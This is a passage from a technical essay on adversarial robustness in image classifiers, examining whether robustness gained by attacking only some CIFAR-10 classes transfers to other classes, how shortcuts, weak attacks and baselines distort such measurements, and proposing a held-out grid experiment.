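A network can have such a bias without special training. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 test images, and overall accuracy fell to 41.6%. Accuracy was much higher on frogs than on the other classes, but the network also labelled many noisy images of other classes as frogs. A researcher who tested only noisy frogs could have mistaken this bias for high robustness.

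This kind of bias could have produced a pattern in Losch and colleagues' results. In all ten single-class networks, the attacked class was more robust than under full adversarial training, by 14 points on average. The networks may have learned to treat the attack as a sign of the class, but this is an inference from the scores that Losch and colleagues do not make themselves.

There are reasons to doubt that the network relied heavily on traces of the attack to identify cats. The training attack searches for the change that raises the loss most. If the network used some trace of the attack as evidence for "cat", the attack could raise the loss by not leaving that trace. Blur cannot adapt in this way. The network also classified 91% of clean test images correctly. Even if it recognised every clean cat, it must have been right about at least 90% of the other clean images, so it did not label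 every doubtful image a cat.

Attacks with only one step are easier to recognise. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), networks trained on the fast gradient sign method classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. The paper calls this label leaking and explains that a one-step attack computed from the true label makes a simple, predictable change that the network learns to recognise. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect with attacks that did not use the true label, so the label may not be essential. It also argues that after training on one-step attacks, a step along the gradient can lower the loss instead of raising it. Losch and colleagues trained with seven-step attacks and tested with AutoAttack, which leaves less room for either effect.

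The attacked class may also do better because the other classes compete with it less. Full adversarial training pushes the network to keep a safe margin around every class, and widening the margin around cats can narrow the one around dogs. If training attacks only cats, it doesn't push for a competing margin around dogs. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) found 200 pictures of cats that the network classified as dogs when attacked. After they removed dogs from the training set and retrained the network, 119 of the 200 became robust instead of being misclassified as something else. In another experiment, they kept the dogs but reduced the weight on their robustness from 6 to 0.5. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% on cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% on dogs. Training still attacked every class, so the gain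 for cats did not need a shortcut.

Competition does not explain everything either. If it did, the classes most similar to the attacked one would suffer most. Cars and trucks each do worst when training attacks the other, but dogs score 25% when training attacks cats, which is the best score they get without being attacked themselves.

A confusion table, which lists the classes that the network assigns to the images of each true class, would help to decide. Tian and colleagues give one row of such a table for an adversarially trained network. Of 1,000 attacked cats, the network classified 262 correctly and called 254 dogs, 139 frogs, 113 deer and 33 trucks. Losch and colleagues report how many attacked images of each class survive, but not what the others turn into. For a network that trained with attacks only on cats, the two explanations predict different errors:

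| Explanation | Misclassified dogs become | Misclassified trucks become | Trucks with perturbations copied from attacked cats become |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack signals "cat" | mostly cats | mostly cats | often cats |
| The other classes compete less | mostly cats | mostly cars or planes | rarely cats |

A class can score highly just because the network predicts it most often, so the table should also cover clean images. When Benz and colleagues gave cats 100 times the usual weight in ordinary training, clean accuracy on cats rose from 83.7% to 97.0%, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%. The average for the other nine classes must therefore have dropped from about 94% to 57%.

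Adding random noise with the same L2 norm as the attacks to the training images of the other nine classes would weaken the shortcut, because cats would no longer be the only altered images. The network might still learn to tell noise from an attack, so the confusion table would remain useful.

### A benchmark for shortcuts

In *DiagViB-6*, Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021) built images in which they could control the available shortcuts. The images show handwritten digits that vary in shape, colour, texture, size, position and lightness. The network has to name one of these attributes, each of which takes three values in any one experiment. If every "2" in training is blue, colour offers a "shortcut opportunity". If the other digits appear in several colours, that is a "generalisation opportunity", because it is evidence that colour does not determine shape.

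When each value of one attribute always came with its own value of another, ResNet-18 often learned the wrong attribute. When it did, its accuracy on new combinations was close to zero, compared with 33% for guessing. The network never learned texture in place of another attribute, but when texture was the correct attribute, it could learn any of the others instead.

One of the tests by Eulig and colleagues resembles single-class attack training. In the training data, every "2" is blue, while "3" and "4" each appear in both red and green. A network could learn from the "3"s and "4"s that colour is irrelevant, and so recognise a red "2". The networks mostly failed to do so. Compared with training in which every digit had its own colour, the average gain was within a few points of zero for nearly all attributes. Lightness was the main exception, with gains of 15 to 32 points that varied a lot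 between datasets. Eulig and colleagues conclude that none of the networks they tested carries generalisation opportunities over from one class to another.

A clean cat is the counterpart of the red "2", since training contained only attacked cats. Losch and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of 50% on cats, so it recognised at least about half of the clean ones. Networks therefore seem to associate a class less strongly with an L2-bounded perturbation than with a colour. But the perturbation is also much less visible than colour, so this comparison does not show that networks would avoid the shortcut with heavier perturbations.

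### Some classes are always easier

Tian and colleagues found that under full adversarial training, the largest gap in robust accuracy between two classes was about 6 points on MNIST, 40 to 50 on CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, and up to 80 on ImageNet. Adversarial training widens gaps that already exist. In Benz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, clean accuracy on the worst class was about 9 points below the average after ordinary training and about 30 points below after adversarial training. Networks of different designs tend to do badly on the same classes, which suggests the cause lies in the data. Both groups point to classes that resemble each other, such as cats and dogs.

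A raw score on a never-attacked class therefore mixes transfer with the difficulty of the class. To separate them, one can divide the robustness gained by the robustness that full adversarial training gives the same classes:

$$S(A)=\frac{\sum_{c\notin A}\big(R_c(A)-R_c(\varnothing)\big)}{\sum_{c\notin A}\big(R_c(\text{all})-R_c(\varnothing)\big)}$$

Here R_c(A) is the robust accuracy on class c when only the classes in A are attacked during training, R_c(all) is the robust accuracy when every class is attacked, and R_c(∅) is the robust accuracy when none are, which is practically zero. When only cats are attacked, the robust accuracies of the other nine classes add up to 339, which is 52% of the 646 they reach under full adversarial training. When only cars are attacked, the sum is 154 out of 602, or 26%. By this measure too, attacking cats is about twice as useful as attacking cars.

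The table applies the same calculation to all ten classes. "Share given" is S(A) when the class is the only one attacked. "Share received" is the class's average robust accuracy in the nine networks trained without attacks on it, divided by its robust accuracy under full adversarial training.

| Class | Share given | Average when never attacked | Full adversarial training | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
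| Plane | 38% | 33% | 77% | 43% |
| Car | 26% | 55% | 85% | 65% |
| Bird | 49% | 18% | 53% | 35% |
| Cat | 52% | 7% | 41% | 17% |
| Deer | 49% | 11% | 60% | 18% |
| Dog | 49% | 18% | 53% | 35% |
| Frog | 42% | 21% | 77% | 27% |
| Horse | 40% | 41% | 79% | 52% |
| Ship | 36% | 33% | 81% | 40% |
| Truck | 32% | 48% | 81% | 60% |

Deer are more robust than birds or dogs under full adversarial training, but less robust than either when deer images are never attacked during training. Without the full-training baseline, one might wrongly attribute the second result to deer being hard to protect. Frogs and planes are equally robust under full training, but frogs recover much less of that robustness from attacks on other classes.

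The share also has weaknesses, because it depends on the baseline. Full adversarial training does not set a ceiling, since birds reach 80% when training attacks them alone, though the bias described above may inflate that figure. When training attacks cats, birds score 28%, which is 53% of their score under full adversarial training and 35% of their score when training attacks only birds. The baseline also has to match the perturbation, because the most vulnerable class can change. In Benz and colleagues' experiments, cats were the most vulnerable class under adversarial attack, but dogs were the most vulnerable under most ordinary corruptions, such as frost.

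### Perturbations that training already covered

A test perturbation can have a different name from the training perturbation and still lie inside the training budget. For an image with d values, the L2 length of a change is at most √d times its largest single value:

$$\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so an L-infinity change of 2/255 has an L2 length of at most 0.43. A network trained with an L2 budget of 0.5 has already trained against every such change, so withstanding them is not transfer to a new type of perturbation. The same is true of any L-infinity budget up to about 2.3/255.

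The largest L-infinity budget that an L2 budget fully covers depends on the size of the image. Losch and colleagues crop their ImageNet-200 images to 224 × 224 pixels, which gives 150,528 values. At that size, an L2 budget of 3.0 covers all L-infinity changes only up to 1.97/255, just short of a 2/255 budget. In the opposite direction, training a CIFAR network on L-infinity changes of 8/255 covers all L2 changes only up to a length of 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual L2 budget.

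The common L-infinity test at 8/255 allows perturbations with L2 lengths of up to 1.74, so a good score there shows robustness well beyond the L2 training budget of 0.5. Testing at a series of budgets, which Kang and colleagues recommend for transfer between perturbation types in general, would be more informative. If accuracy holds up to 2.3/255 and then drops sharply, overlap explains most of the apparent transfer.

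Researchers need to check each blurred picture separately, because how far blur moves a picture depends on its content. Blurring a plane against a clear blue sky changes few pixel values by much, so the result may lie within an L2 distance of 0.5 from the original, while blurring a bird among leaves changes far more. Researchers can measure the distance between each picture and its blurred version, and count only the blurred pictures that fall outside the L2 budget.

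### Attacks that fail to find the weakness

Weak attacks exaggerate some classes' robustness more than others'. Tian and colleagues tested a defence called hypersphere embedding, whose networks spread their probabilities fairly evenly over the classes, which makes it hard for ordinary PGD to find a useful direction. They multiplied the raw scores by 50 inside the attack, which sharpens the probabilities without changing the predicted class. Measured robust accuracy fell from 60.7% to 50.4% overall. It fell from 47.9% to 23.0% for deer and from 34.5% to 17.6% for cats, but only from 70.5% to 66.9% for horses.

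Failed attacks during training can instead make transfer look absent. Losch and colleagues repeated their experiments with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. When they attacked only the hardest tenth of the training images, robust accuracy dropped to 0% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Attacking the easiest tenth or a random tenth did not cause this collapse. They compare the collapse to catastrophic overfitting, a known failure of one-step adversarial training in which the network learns to withstand the training attack but not a stronger one. Using ten smaller steps reduced the problem but did not remove it.

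This zero is weak evidence about whether robustness from hard images carries over, because the network may never have become robust on the hard images either. Testing the attacked training images with both the training attack and AutoAttack would help check this. If the network withstands the first but not the second, it had no real robustness on those images to transfer. Tramèr and Boneh found a related problem on MNIST, where training against L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together gave only 50% robust accuracy. They attribute this partly to gradients that had become uninformative.

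*Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) reports a suspiciously small drop in accuracy under attack. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 0.03, or about 7.7/255. In their variant of adversarial training, the label also marks attacked images as attacked. This network reached a robust accuracy of 67% under 40-step PGD, compared with 30% for standard adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 73%, so the attack lowered accuracy by only six points.

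Other measurements make 67% hard to believe. Kaufmann and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 38.9% at about half Amerehi and Healy's perturbation budget. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 5.9% accuracy under Amerehi and Healy's attack but fell to 0% under Kaufmann and colleagues' attack, even though the budget was smaller. Amerehi and Healy's attack was therefore probably weak, and training the network to flag attacks may also have made its gradients less useful to the attacker. AutoAttack would be a much better test.

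### Recognising the picture in the first place

Because robust accuracy also depends on clean accuracy, Losch and colleagues report what they call the attack defence rate as well, the share of correctly classified images for which AutoAttack fails. The relation between the scores is simple:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times\text{attack defence rate}$$

Robust accuracy can fall without the network becoming easier to attack. If clean accuracy on a class falls from 90% to 60% while the defence rate stays at 50%, robust accuracy falls from 45% to 30% only because the network has become worse at recognising the class.

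The effect can also hide part of an improvement. When Losch and colleagues attacked only cats during training, adding TRADES with β = 12 raised robust accuracy over all ten classes from 39.0% to 46.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 91% to 81%. The defence rate rose from about 43% to 57%, nearly twice the gain in robust accuracy. Under full adversarial training, the defence rate is about 77%.

The defence rate can mislead as well, because it covers only the images each network classifies correctly before the attack, and these differ between networks. Suppose one network recognises 50 of 100 cats and still recognises 40 of them under attack, while another recognises 90 and still recognises 60. The defence rates are 80% and 67%, which favours the first network. But its 50 cats may be the easy ones, and the second network might still recognise 45 of them under attack. A fairer comparison uses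 only the images that both networks classify correctly before the attack.

### Combinations the network has already met

Losch and colleagues trained their networks from scratch for the main experiments, so they know exactly which classes appeared under attack during training. Researchers who start from a pretrained network, as Amerehi and Healy do, cannot always be sure, because the pretraining data include many blurred and tilted photographs of, for example, cats. The data are unlikely to include L2-bounded attacks, which have to be computed against a particular network, so the problem is smaller for these attacks unless the pretraining was itself adversarial.

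Even a small leak of held-out combinations into pretraining could matter. In one of Eulig and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-18 had to recognise digits, each of which had its own colour in training. Its accuracy on digits in the wrong colour was zero, but rose to 98% when 5% of the training images broke that pairing. If a held-out combination appeared in pretraining at a similar rate, a network could look systematic only because it had already trained on that combination.

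Data augmentation can cause the same leak without any pretraining. Losch and colleagues' training code randomly rotates every picture by up to two degrees, and also applies flips and colour changes. This is harmless in a study of L2 attacks, but if rotation were one of the perturbations under test, training would already have included slightly rotated pictures of every held-out class.

Pretraining also changes which shortcuts a network uses. Most networks in Eulig and colleagues' study relied heavily on position. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet did so less often, and when the task was to predict position, it sometimes used colour instead. Results from networks trained from scratch may therefore not hold for pretrained ones. The best control is the same pretrained network fine-tuned on clean images only, because its score on the held-out combination shows how well it does without training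 on perturbed images. A stricter test would remove the held-out class from the pretraining data.

### The missing experiment

All the subset experiments use one perturbation type at a time and leave some classes without any perturbations in training. Testing held-out combinations would require training different classes on different perturbation types, so that every class has perturbed training examples but none of a particular type. A literature search found no study that does this.

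Several papers come close to testing whether robustness transfers to new combinations of perturbation and class. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) trains with a separate perturbation for each class, but all the perturbations are of the same type. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) trains on clean images and six corruptions, and tests on 160 ways of applying several corruptions in sequence. These sequences are new to the model, but it sees every class with every corruption during training. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, and each device might face a different kind of attack. *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (2023) describes this situation as "still under explored". If the devices also held different classes, this setup would test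 transfer to new combinations.

The first section's grid of ten classes and three perturbation types, with 20 training cells and ten test cells, could serve as the design. The experiment needs four kinds of network. The three that train under attack should see the same total number of attacked images:

| Network | Cells attacked in training | What its score in a test cell measures |
|---|---|---|
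| Ordinary | none | robustness without any attacks |
| Missing type | 20 (two types, all classes) | robustness gained from other types |
| Held-out grid | 20 (two types per class) | robustness to the held-out combination |
| Full grid | all 30 | robustness after direct training |

The missing-type network, which is trained on rotation and blur alone, is the important control. Suppose, for illustration, that it scores 10% on L2-attacked cats, while the network trained on the full grid scores 41% and the one trained on the held-out grid scores 25%. The 10 points arise without any training on L2 attacks, so they should be subtracted from both other scores. Training on L2 attacks against other classes then accounts for (25 − 10)/(41 − 10), or 48%, of the gain from the full grid. Dividing 25 by 41 would give 61%, because it counts those 10 points as transfer.

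A network may be able to recognise the perturbation type and use it to rule out classes. *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples* (2022) describes a classifier trained to distinguish perturbations from PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and rotation and blur should be much easier to tell apart. In the held-out grid, planes, cats, frogs and trucks are never paired with L2 attacks, so an L2 attack is evidence against all four. In Tian and colleagues' results, attacked cats were often misclassified as frogs. If a network trained on the held-out grid misclassifies cats as dogs, deer and birds but hardly ever as frogs, while one trained on the full grid still misclassifies them as frogs, the first network has probably learned this shortcut.

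Another way to test this would be to train on 10, 15, 20 and 25 cells of the grid and see whether adversarial robustness on new combinations improves with the number of cells. When Eulig and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to predict size, with colour as the shortcut, its accuracy on new combinations rose from 1% to 19%, 42% and 53% as they added one, two and three further combinations to the training data.

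The choice of perturbations can avoid several of the earlier problems. Rotation and blur each depend on a single number, so a researcher can test closely spaced angles and blur widths without gradients, and can use AutoAttack for the L2 column. The augmentation should leave out random rotation, and the blur should be strong enough to take most pictures outside the L2 budget.

One held-out pattern and one training run would not be enough to establish transfer. In *Complexity Induction* (2026), a small network learned ten combinations of colour and shape and then had to name two it had never seen. With a training method meant to help it do this, accuracy on the unseen combinations ranged from below 10% to above 90% across 80 runs with different random starting points. The method worked on average for red circles and yellow triangles, but it failed on one of the two combinations in another held-out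 pair.

Using three versions of the grid, each with different cells held out, would help with the choice of cells. Cats could miss L2 attacks in the first version, rotation in the second and blur in the third. If every other class also misses a different perturbation in each version, each of the 30 cells is held out exactly once. With five runs of everything, this takes 40 networks: 15 held-out, 15 missing-type, five full-grid and five ordinary. Losch and colleagues trained about that many on CIFAR-10 just to compare their choice of classes with random ones.
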